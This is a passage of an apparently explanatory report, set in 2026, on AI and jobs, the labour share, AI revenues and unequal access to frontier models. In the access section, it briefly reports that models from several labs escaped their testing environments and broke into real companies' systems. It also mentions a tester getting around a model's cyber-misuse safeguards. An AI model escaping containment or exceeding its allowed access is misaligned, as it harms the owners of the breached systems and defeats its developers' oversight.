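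This does not mean that employers did so. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to measured exposure, and Meng and Chen made several of their choices after seeing the results. Still, the calculation means that "no clear effect" is a much weaker finding than "no effect", and headlines often confuse the two.

### Asking the workers

*ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans, conducted in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job since 2023 because of AI. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had won a promotion they connected with it.

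Three per cent of 160 million workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. Neither figure is reliable as a total. The 3% comes from fewer than 40 people, who may not know why their employer let them go, and a few careless answers would change it a lot. The survey also left out unemployed people, including anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

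In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), a much larger share, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34, said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. The two results can be reconciled because this poll also counts people who only know someone who lost a job. If 3% of workers have lost a job this way, someone who knows ten workers has about a 26% chance of knowing at least one who has.

The layoff counts, the surveys and the payroll data can all be right, because they measure different things. At the claims office that went from 100 clerks to 91, Goldman would count no layoffs. Dixon's question wouldn't capture the change either, since people who were never hired have no job loss to report. If the people the office would have hired became home health aides instead, unemployment would not rise. The change would show up only in a study that tracked young people in clerical jobs.

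The affected group is also too small to move the national figures much. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Even if AI had caused the whole 21-point gap, the missing jobs would equal only about 0.9% of the sample's employment.

### Clerical workers

Clerks are exposed to AI in much the same way as programmers, but losing their jobs would be harder on them. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could manage a change of job. According to Brookings, the index is based on workers' savings, their age, the number of jobs nearby, and whether their skills are useful in other occupations.

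Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. They tend to work in fields like marketing, finance and science, according to CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*. But 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, and Manning and Aguirre find them mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Web designers and secretaries, for example, are both highly exposed, but secretaries are much less able to adapt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

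About 5.2 million of these vulnerable workers, or roughly 86%, are women. Mark Muro of Brookings told CBS that this has more to do with "what women do in the economy" than with the women themselves.

The index describes what could happen if people were displaced, and is not evidence that anyone has been. It may also overstate the prospects of the other 26.5 million, because transferable skills help only if the jobs they transfer to still exist, and a marketing specialist's best alternatives may be just as exposed to AI.

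Like the index, the payroll data show that women are more exposed than men. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample, 43.8% of women work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32.4% of men.

| Ages 22 to 25, change per year since November 2022 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Least exposed fifth | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Difference | 5.8 points | 5.2 points |

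Young women have done worse than young men in both AI-exposed and unexposed jobs, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between the sexes. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is only slightly wider for women. They suffer more mainly because more of them work in exposed jobs.

There is less evidence about clerks specifically, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report two findings about groups of jobs that include clerical ones. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, which include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. In occupations with few graduates, many of them clerical, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers of about 30. They think experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

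More encouragingly, the Danish study found that people who used chatbots were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and office support was one of the most common destinations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people into jobs that need no formal qualification. This means more competition for the clerks already in those jobs. None of these studies covers clerks abroad who do outsourced work for American or Danish companies.

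The people who have been missing out on jobs are mostly not the people who would be hurt most by losing one. A 23-year-old who cannot get an office job can still train for something else. A 55-year-old secretary with few savings has kept her job so far, because employers have mostly cut hiring rather than staff. If Briggs is right that companies wait for a recession to automate, she is the one at risk. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman already sees signs of this among people who have lost their jobs, with workers 35 and over hit hardest and job searches taking about five weeks longer.

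### What data would settle the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records on every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Such records would show whether the young people missing from ADP's firms are working elsewhere, but not why they are missing.

To find that out, researchers would need to know which firms use AI and for what. ADP hides the names of its clients, so nobody can match its payroll records to information about AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states, using Anthropic's data on where people use Claude most. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. But the decline was steepest in the West, which has many technology companies, and those had other reasons to stop hiring.

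The Danish study has the right kind of data, and repeating it with records from 2025 and 2026 would test whether agents have changed the result. Meng and Chen would add a measure of how many hours each occupation spends using AI. The national comparisons would also need much more precise estimates. In one covering 686 occupations, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, would need to fall by 51% to 64% before researchers could rule out that employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts.

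Firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't. For example, a company may both buy AI and hire people because it is growing. A large insurer could avoid this problem by introducing an AI system at randomly chosen offices and comparing how many beginners each office hired over the next two or three years. This experiment would still miss any effect on the insurer's competitors.

The next recovery in hiring will be an easier test of whether AI is reducing young people's employment in occupations exposed to it. If a weak job market is to blame instead, their employment should catch up once employers start hiring again. If it does not, and the gap begins to spread to workers in their thirties and forties, AI will be much harder to rule out.

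## Has income moved from wages to profits?

When profits grow faster than pay, workers' share of income falls, even if nearly all of them keep their jobs. This has been happening in the United States, where workers' share of what businesses produce is at its lowest since at least 1947. But most of the drop came before employers had AI that could do office work, and the sharp fall in the past year has more to do with rising prices than with machines.

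### The official figures

The labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The newsletter Popular Information reports that the same series was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Workers therefore receive about $11 less of every $100 that businesses produce than they did in early 2000, and almost $1 of that drop came between the first and second quarters of 2026.

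The labour share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that unit labour costs, what firms pay workers per unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. The labour share is unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it fell unless prices fell at least as fast.

A broader measure, employees' wages and benefits as a share of all income, did fall. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This could be the first full year with the share below half since records began in 1929. The 49.6% figure is lower than the Bureau's partly because it leaves out self-employed people's earnings.

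U.S. corporate profits grew by 23% in a year, while the economy grew by 6%, both before adjusting for inflation. The dollar amounts in EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) imply that profits rose to 13.37% of GDP from about 11.5% a year earlier.

Statisticians will revise the recent figures. When the Bureau published its labour share figure of 52.8%, the official estimate of second-quarter economic growth was 1.5%. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) now puts it at 2.2%. That revision alone would change the labour share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

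### What counts as income?

DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, believe the official series makes workers' position look worse than it is. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, they break down each dollar of income in the second quarter of 2026.

| Part of income | Cents |
|---|---|
| Employees' wages and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after corporate tax, interest and rents | nearly 17 |
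| Income of self-employed people and business partners | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

Depreciation is the cost of replacing buildings, machines and software as they wear out. DiSalvo and York leave it out because owners cannot spend this money without running down what they own. They also leave out the two kinds of tax, because that money goes to the government rather than to workers or owners. A new tariff, for example, lowers the official labour share even though the Treasury gets the revenue.

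The remainder is net income. Employees receive 68.3% of it, owners of capital receive 22.6%, and self-employed people and partners receive the other 9.1%. Economists disagree about how to classify that last share.

A dentist who owns a practice earns money partly by working and partly by owning the equipment. The Bureau assumes that business owners earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector and counts the rest as income from capital. If the dentist makes $300,000 from 2,000 hours of work and employees average $50 an hour, the Bureau counts $100,000 as labour income and $200,000 as capital income. Yet patients pay mostly for the dentist's skill. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method assigned less than a fifth of business owners' income to capital in 1990 and assigns about half today.

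The official series also covers only non-farm businesses, which make up about 76% of the economy. Adding government and non-profit organisations would raise the labour share. Leaving out farms makes comparisons with the 1940s misleading, because farmers then earned about 6% of all income.

DiSalvo and York calculate that employees received about 69% of net income in the late 1940s, 75% in the 1970s and 68.3% now. They say labour's share has returned roughly to where it started, and they reject the idea that it has never been so low.

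But labour's share is back at its late-1940s level only if the calculation leaves out self-employed people, who received about 18% of net income then. DiSalvo and York themselves say that such income is probably mostly pay for work. If all of it counts as labour income, labour received about 87% of net income in the late 1940s, 83% in 2000 and 77% in 2026. The fall since 2000 is then about half as large as in the official series. DiSalvo and York are right that capital does not take half of America's income, but their figures give much less support to the claim that workers are back where they used to be.

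Looking only at corporations avoids the problem of the self-employed, but changes in tax law encouraged many owners to reorganise their companies so that they could take their earnings as profit instead of salary. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the decline to this relabelling. If the same fraction applied to the official series, more than seven of the eleven points would remain. The relabelled income goes mostly to high earners such as doctors, consultants and financiers, so counting it as pay would not make an ordinary clerk better off.

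Bernstein adds that the labour share is an average that includes the highest salaries. It can hold steady while most employees fall behind.

### Profits that companies keep

ITIF, the think tank that defends replacing labour with technology, makes a different argument in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026). The paper compares how much each kind of income grew between early 2015 and early 2026.

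| Kind of income | Growth |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
| Rental income, including what homeowners save by not renting | 92% |
| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |
| Dividends and interest | 52% |

Long points out that dividends and interest grew more slowly than wages. Companies kept most of the growth in profits, and they can use that money for research and new equipment. Some of the income that did not go to wages went to homeowners and the government.

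Profits that a company keeps still belong to its shareholders. If the company reinvests $100 sensibly, its shares should be worth about $100 more, and the owners can sell some of them if they want cash. Companies also use profits to buy back their own shares, which pays shareholders without counting as a dividend. In Piketty's theory, the rich pull ahead because they reinvest their returns. Long's table is good evidence that shareholders were not the only people who gained, but it also shows profits growing much faster than wages.

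Owners seem to be earning more on their capital. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, quoted in Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, found that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies is high by past standards and rose around the time of the pandemic. This would be hard to explain if the fall in the labour share were only a matter of definitions.

### The business cycle and the longer decline

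The labour share also moves with booms and recessions. Before 2000 it usually rose in a recession, because output fell faster than pay, and dropped as the economy recovered. Later in the expansion, employers had to compete for workers and the share rose again.

*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, compares the years since the pandemic with this pattern. The labor share stayed around 63% for much of the period after the Second World War. It fell steeply after the recessions of 2001 and 2008 and recovered little either time. After the pandemic it followed the older pattern more closely, rising sharply, declining modestly and then levelling off at 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level.

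On this account, the large break came in the 2000s, and part of the recent decline may reverse if the expansion lasts. But the analysis appeared in June, before the Bureau published the 52.8% figure. The share has since fallen again instead of levelling off, which Bernstein finds unusual when unemployment is low and workers should be in a good position to ask for more.

The New York Fed economists also asked whether the economy had moved towards industries that pay out less of their income in wages. Suppose half of all output comes from hospitals, where workers get 70% of the income, and half from factories, where they get 40%. Workers' average share is then 55%. If factories grow to 60% of output, the average drops to 52%, although workers' share hasn't changed in either industry. The average also drops to 52% if the mix stays the same and workers' share falls by three points in both industries.

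Researchers found that the decline in wages' share of income between 2019 and 2024 occurred entirely within industries, as it had after the two earlier recessions. The growth of industries with low wage shares, such as technology, therefore doesn't explain it. The finding doesn't identify what caused the decline within industries, which could include automation, weaker unions or higher prices.

### How much could AI explain?

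About nine of the eleven points of decline in labour's share had occurred by early 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT came out, and AI cannot explain losses that came before it. The share was then about 54.6%, calculated by dividing the Bureau's index of unit labour costs by its index of prices. DiSalvo and York likewise find that capital's share of net income rose most in 2020 and 2021.

The share was still about 54.6% in the middle of 2025, and then it fell by 1.8 points in a year. Bernstein gives a formula that helps to explain why:

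change in labour share = growth in hourly pay − inflation − productivity growth

| Year to the second quarter | Hourly pay | Prices | Output per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +4.3% | +2.0% | +2.1% | +0.2% |
| 2026 | +3.5% | +4.7% | +2.1% | −3.3% |

*The last column is the change as a percentage of the share itself. The figures are for the business sector, including farms.*

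Output per hour grew by 2.1% in both years, the same as its average rate since 1947. It would probably have grown faster if machines had suddenly begun replacing workers on a large scale. In the second year, prices rose much more, partly because of oil, and pay rose less, so companies were charging more for each thing they sold without paying much more to make it.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also doubts that AI is the main cause. He says in *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind high profits largely predate the AI boom and came from ordinary automation, investment and cautious hiring. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics, quoted by EconoTimes, attributes companies' larger share to weak unions, dominant firms, tariffs, lower taxes and cheaper borrowing.

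The time workers save with AI gives a rough limit on one part of its effect on the labour share. In the surveys Meng and Chen used, working Americans said AI saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers kept the whole benefit, by cutting those hours or getting more work for the same pay, the labour share would be 0.8 to 1.2 points lower. That would be a noticeable part of the recent fall but only about a tenth of the fall since 2000.

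The calculation leaves out AI that works without a person using it, and clerks who don't ask for a raise because they fear being replaced. It also leaves out the profits of companies that sell AI and the equipment for it, which could lower the labour share even if their customers dismissed no one.

### Where the AI money has gone

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). That is about $68 billion a year, equal to 0.2% of US GDP. Yet the company made an operating loss of $567 million, spending about $103 for every $100 of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the current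 rate.

Anthropic does not yet make a profit from offices that use Claude, and much of what they pay goes to its computing suppliers. Anthropic's investors may still become very rich if the company earns large profits later.

Cloud companies' profit from renting out chips depends on how long the chips remain useful. A company might buy $30 billion of chips, rent them out for $12 billion a year and spend $2 billion a year on electricity. If the chips last five years, they lose $6 billion of value each year and the company makes $4 billion a year. If they last three, they lose $10 billion a year and the company makes nothing. A measure that ignores depreciation shows $10 billion a year going to capital in both cases. DiSalvo and York's point about depreciation therefore matters more for AI than for office buildings, and it will matter more as data centres become a larger part of the economy.

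The gain to makers of chips and servers is clearer. Roytburg reports that US net imports of the large computers used for AI have reached a rate of $450 billion a year, up from roughly $50 billion through 2023. According to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after a long period in which they usually fell. While chips are scarce, part of what their makers earn is economic rent.

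Much of this money leaves the country. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to US GDP. That weakens Imas's point that owners' investment keeps up total spending, because people abroad do most of the work of making an imported machine.

Some of the money does reach American workers. Baker mentions widespread reports that other businesses cannot find construction workers because data centre builders have hired them. Those workers are well placed to ask for more pay.

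Much less is known about the firms that use AI. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter, while labour costs per unit rose only 0.4%. But the figures include companies that don't use AI, and higher prices would produce the same pattern. Daco thinks AI has so far mainly helped large firms pull ahead of small ones. In the 1990s a few technology companies also gained first, and then cheap software spread and wages rose, but there is no guarantee that this will happen again.

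Customers' gains are the hardest to find because a lower price is not anyone's income. Prices have been rising overall, so savings from AI have been too small to show in the total. Some services could still have become cheaper, and national accounts don't record the gain to a tenant who gets free legal advice from a chatbot.

The evidence of gains is therefore strongest for hardware suppliers. Model developers have very large sales but no steady profits yet, and their shareholders' gains so far rest largely on expected future profits.

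### Who owns the shares?

The richest 1% of American households held 50.2% of corporate shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026). The next 9% held 37.2% and the poorer half held 1.1%, which leaves 11.5% for the 40% in between. If AI added $1 trillion to the value of these shares and everyone's holdings rose in proportion, the poorer half of households would gain $11 billion in total.

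Rich people also spend less of each extra dollar. Bayraktar uses Federal Reserve estimates that the top fifth of earners spend 0.8 cents of an additional dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Combining these with the ownership figures gives:

0.874 × 0.8 cents + 0.126 × 7.5 cents ≈ 1.6 cents

A dollar of stock market gains from AI supports about 1.6 cents of consumption. More than half of that consumption comes from the people who together own only an eighth of the shares. If everyone owned an equal amount of stock, the same dollar would support about 6.2 cents.

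This figure is a calculation, and nobody has measured how people spent their gains from AI stocks. It also applies the spending habits of the top fifth by income to a different group, the top tenth by wealth. The 1.6 cents is larger than it sounds, because economists usually measure such effects per year, and a dollar of shares might bring in only about five cents of income a year.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Baker's claim that stock gains are driving consumption growth. At 1.6 cents per dollar of gains, a $10 trillion rise in the value of shares would add about $160 billion of spending, or 0.5% of GDP. If Baker is right, either the gains have been very large or shareholders are spending more than 1.6 cents of each dollar.

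Bayraktar also asks whether AI is raising or lowering overall consumption, and finds the US economy close to the line between the two. The answer depends on assumed changes in workers' pay, and slightly different assumptions reverse it.

### Figures that would show an effect

AI could lower the national labour share, but the fall alone would not show who gained. The claims office replaced four of its ten clerks with AI and now pays $300,000 in wages and $60,000 to its AI supplier. Statisticians subtract the supplier's fee from the office's sales to get the office's own income.

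| | Customers get the savings | Owners keep the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Office's sales | $360,000 | $500,000 |
| Office's income after paying for AI | $300,000 | $440,000 |
| Wages | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Labour share at the office | 100% | 68% |
| Labour share of office and supplier together | 83% | 60% |

*The example assumes that the office has no other costs and that the supplier has no staff and buys nothing from other firms.*

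Before the office had AI, it paid out its entire $500,000 in wages. If competition now makes it pass the savings on to customers, a study of claims offices would find no change in the labour share, because the new income from capital goes to the AI supplier. The national labour share would still fall, because income would move from one industry to another. The New York Fed economists found almost no such shifts up to 2024. If the office's owners keep the savings, the labour share falls within the claims industry as well.

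Several figures together would make an AI effect much clearer:

- **Labour shares by AI use.** The share should fall more in firms and industries that hand more work to AI than in similar ones that do not. Researchers would need to add in the income of AI suppliers and allow for ordinary price rises.
- **Productivity over several years.** Growth would have to stay well above 2.1% a year while pay lagged behind. One good quarter is not enough, since business productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.6% two quarters later.
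- **Profits after depreciation.** Separate figures for chip makers, cloud companies and model developers would show which of them are keeping the money and which are passing it on.
- **Prices of exposed services.** If claims handling and bookkeeping became cheaper compared with services that AI cannot do, customers would be getting part of the gain.

The New York Fed's comparison of industries stops in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone. Repeating it with 2025 and 2026 data would be an easy place to start.

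## Who can use the strongest models in practice?

A dismissed claims clerk can use the same AI model as the country's largest insurer, at the same list price. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, is open to all users at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In rich countries, people and firms differ mostly in how much they use such models and what for. But a few organisations get versions that nobody else can buy, and in June the US government cut off everyone's access to the best Claude models with a single letter. The gap between countries is wider, because many people have no computer or electricity, and most countries that use AI have to buy it from abroad.

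### Free users and heavy users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Most of them pay nothing. In July, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported more than 50 million paying subscribers and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so about one user in eighteen paid. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look things up.

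Heavy users mostly set a model to work on a coding or research job for hours with little supervision. Axios reports that they also have better tools and earlier access than other users, and hundreds of hours of practice. Some also get previews. OpenAI, for example, first offered its Sol model only to selected partners.

Access to the strongest models may not matter much for ordinary writing. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment wrote faster and better with GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. Access matters more to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, and that can be expensive. Gavois (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that a single prompt to the model could cost up to $33 in September, while the clerk at home charges $36 for an entire claim.

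### Why most businesses still don't use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily.

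The share of employees who use AI is probably higher than the share of businesses that do, because the Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm and a national bank as one business each. Some people also use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't decided to adopt one.

Three-quarters of businesses don't use AI at all, and the price of tokens can't be the reason, since a small firm could try it for a few dollars. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, points to an obstacle that takes longer to overcome. Large productivity gains probably require a firm to build AI into its main processes, which means reorganising work and investing in data and skills. A claims office that keeps half its files on paper has a year of other work to do before it can start, while one with well-kept digital files can start next month.

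### Prices for old abilities and for new ones

The OECD's index of the price of using a language model of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The "meek models" argument relies on a much faster trend, in which a fixed budget runs a model nine times as large each year, though size and quality are different measures.

Competition helps explain the fall. Over the same period, the number of companies developing language models for work such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47. The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best model available at some price. That number has risen from two to eight in the past three years, and a model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months.

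Prices of the newest models have come down too, though less.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 | $40 |

*List prices per million tokens.*

The first price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the second from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the last from the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table understates the fall in cost. Anthropic estimated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that typical work would cost 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, although the list price did not change.

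Leicht argues that the best models have been getting more expensive for years. Over the past five months, however, their prices have fallen, and OpenAI and Anthropic now charge the same, as close rivals often do. But five months is a short time, and buyers can still pay for an advantage. For example, Fable 5.2's fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If a claim file is 50,000 tokens long, a model has to process about 50,000 tokens to answer one question from a clerk. An agent that handles the claim in 20 steps, rereading the whole file at each step, has to process about 1 million.

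| How the model handles the claim | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question and one answer | 50,000 | 1,000 | $0.44 |
| Agent, paying full price each time | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $8.80 |
| Agent, paying less to reread the file | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $1.58 |

*At $8 and $40 per million tokens. The last row uses OpenAI's price of $0.40 per million for text that its servers have stored from an earlier step.*

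Someone who switches from asking one question to using the agent at full price still pays four times as much per claim after an 80% fall in token prices. The OECD warns that the cost of using AI could rise in this way. Newer models offset part of the increase, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens. The last two rows show that setting up an agent well can save more than waiting two years for a price cut, which again favours people with practice.

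### April to June: Mythos, Fable and the export order

Access to some models requires approval as well as money. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and sell at the same price, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. To get Mythos, an organisation has to apply and convince Anthropic that it will use the model for security or biomedical research.

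This arrangement goes back to April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the restriction as a publicity stunt. It adds that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared disinformation.

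On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone. When a user asked about certain topics, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, and said harmless questions would sometimes trigger it. Somebody who tests software for security flaws would have noticed the switch much more than a claims clerk.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

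The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it didn't publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. Those rules are better suited to controlling a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, than to stopping a foreign customer from sending questions to a computer in America. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

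The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

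If Anthropic was right, the order hardly slowed attackers down, because they could have used another model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models of similar ability, which is hard to reconcile with a general concern about security. If Sacks was right, going a few weeks without Fable was a small sacrifice. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found the facts unclear.

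The government let both models return on 1 July. During those 19 days, a claims office that relied on Fable to do the work of four clerks would have fallen about 210 claims behind. But the office could have switched to Opus or to another company's model, since the order covered only Anthropic's two newest. For routine work, the order was mostly a nuisance. It was worse for anyone whose work only the newest models could do, and it showed every customer that access could stop without notice.

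### The November pause

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced more delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to go slowly enough to stay in control. Some reports conflated two Anthropic decisions that affect users differently.

The first is a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the software that checks for dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company has pushed back some launches until they improve. Fable 5.2 stays on sale, so nobody has lost access, but the public will have to wait for its successor even if that model already exists.

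In the second decision, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. It wants to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the delay affects Anthropic's staff as much as its customers.

The security concerns are based on real incidents. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of the environments where their developers were testing them, and some broke into real companies' systems. A model that does this by accident could do much more damage if someone used it to cause harm deliberately.

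Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

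A pause in public releases may widen the gap in access between Anthropic's staff and everyone else, but by less than one might expect, because the company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

It is harder to say who should make these decisions. An executive order in early June asked developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else, and RUSI complains that the threshold for which models count is classified. A company or country disadvantaged by it can't see the criteria or appeal. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets out publicly when its AI Office may demand access to a model. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give some users more access than others, but wants shared standards for doing so. Amodei would like Congress to give a federal agency the power to decide when a pause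 is needed, which would at least mean that the decision followed a procedure instead of arriving in a letter.

### Who uses open-weight models?

Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, but downloadable models lag behind the strongest models by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test.

Many governments seem willing to use alternatives to American models. RUSI reports that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei promotes DeepSeek, another Chinese model, to customers in Africa and Latin America. Other countries are developing models for their own languages and regions, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards such alternatives.

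A downloaded model still needs computers to run on. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the market for cloud computing, according to figures cited by the OECD. A country that switches from Claude to Qwen may still depend on American chips and data centres.

Open models also weaken the case for restricting closed ones. If open models are always four months behind, defenders have only four months to fix the security flaws that the newest closed model can find before any criminal can find them too. Leicht used this argument on 80,000 Hours to explain why Washington would dislike an allied project to build open models that keep close to the best. Four months may seem a tolerable wait to a claims clerk, but it seems alarmingly short to someone responsible for a hospital's computers.

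### What poorer countries lack

Singapore's share of all Claude use is about 4.6 times its share of population, while India's is 0.27 times and Nigeria's is 0.2 times, according to Anthropic data cited by the newsletter Under Development. The average person in Singapore therefore uses Claude about 17 times as much as the average person in India. These figures cover one company's products, and people in poorer countries may be more likely to use a free chatbot or a Chinese model, so the gap in overall AI use could be smaller.

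Many people in sub-Saharan Africa lack the basics needed to use the strongest models. About 600 million have no electricity. About 13% of the region's people have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% are covered but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest device that can go online costs about a month's income.

AI also works less well for people who are missing from its training data. When a dermatology app with a reported accuracy of about 70% was tried on patients in Uganda, its five best guesses included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common problem. Even an AI that correctly spots a tumour is of little use where the drugs to treat it are scarce.

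*Under Development* argues that even a very useful technology may not attract the investment it needs. Electricity has been extremely useful for 140 years, and hundreds of millions of people still don't have it. Mobile phones did spread quickly in Africa, but they met an existing need, since hardly anyone had a landline.

Poor countries also have fewer office jobs for AI to change. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3% in rich ones. Fewer people in poor countries will lose work to AI, but fewer will become more productive with it.

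### Clerks who work for companies abroad

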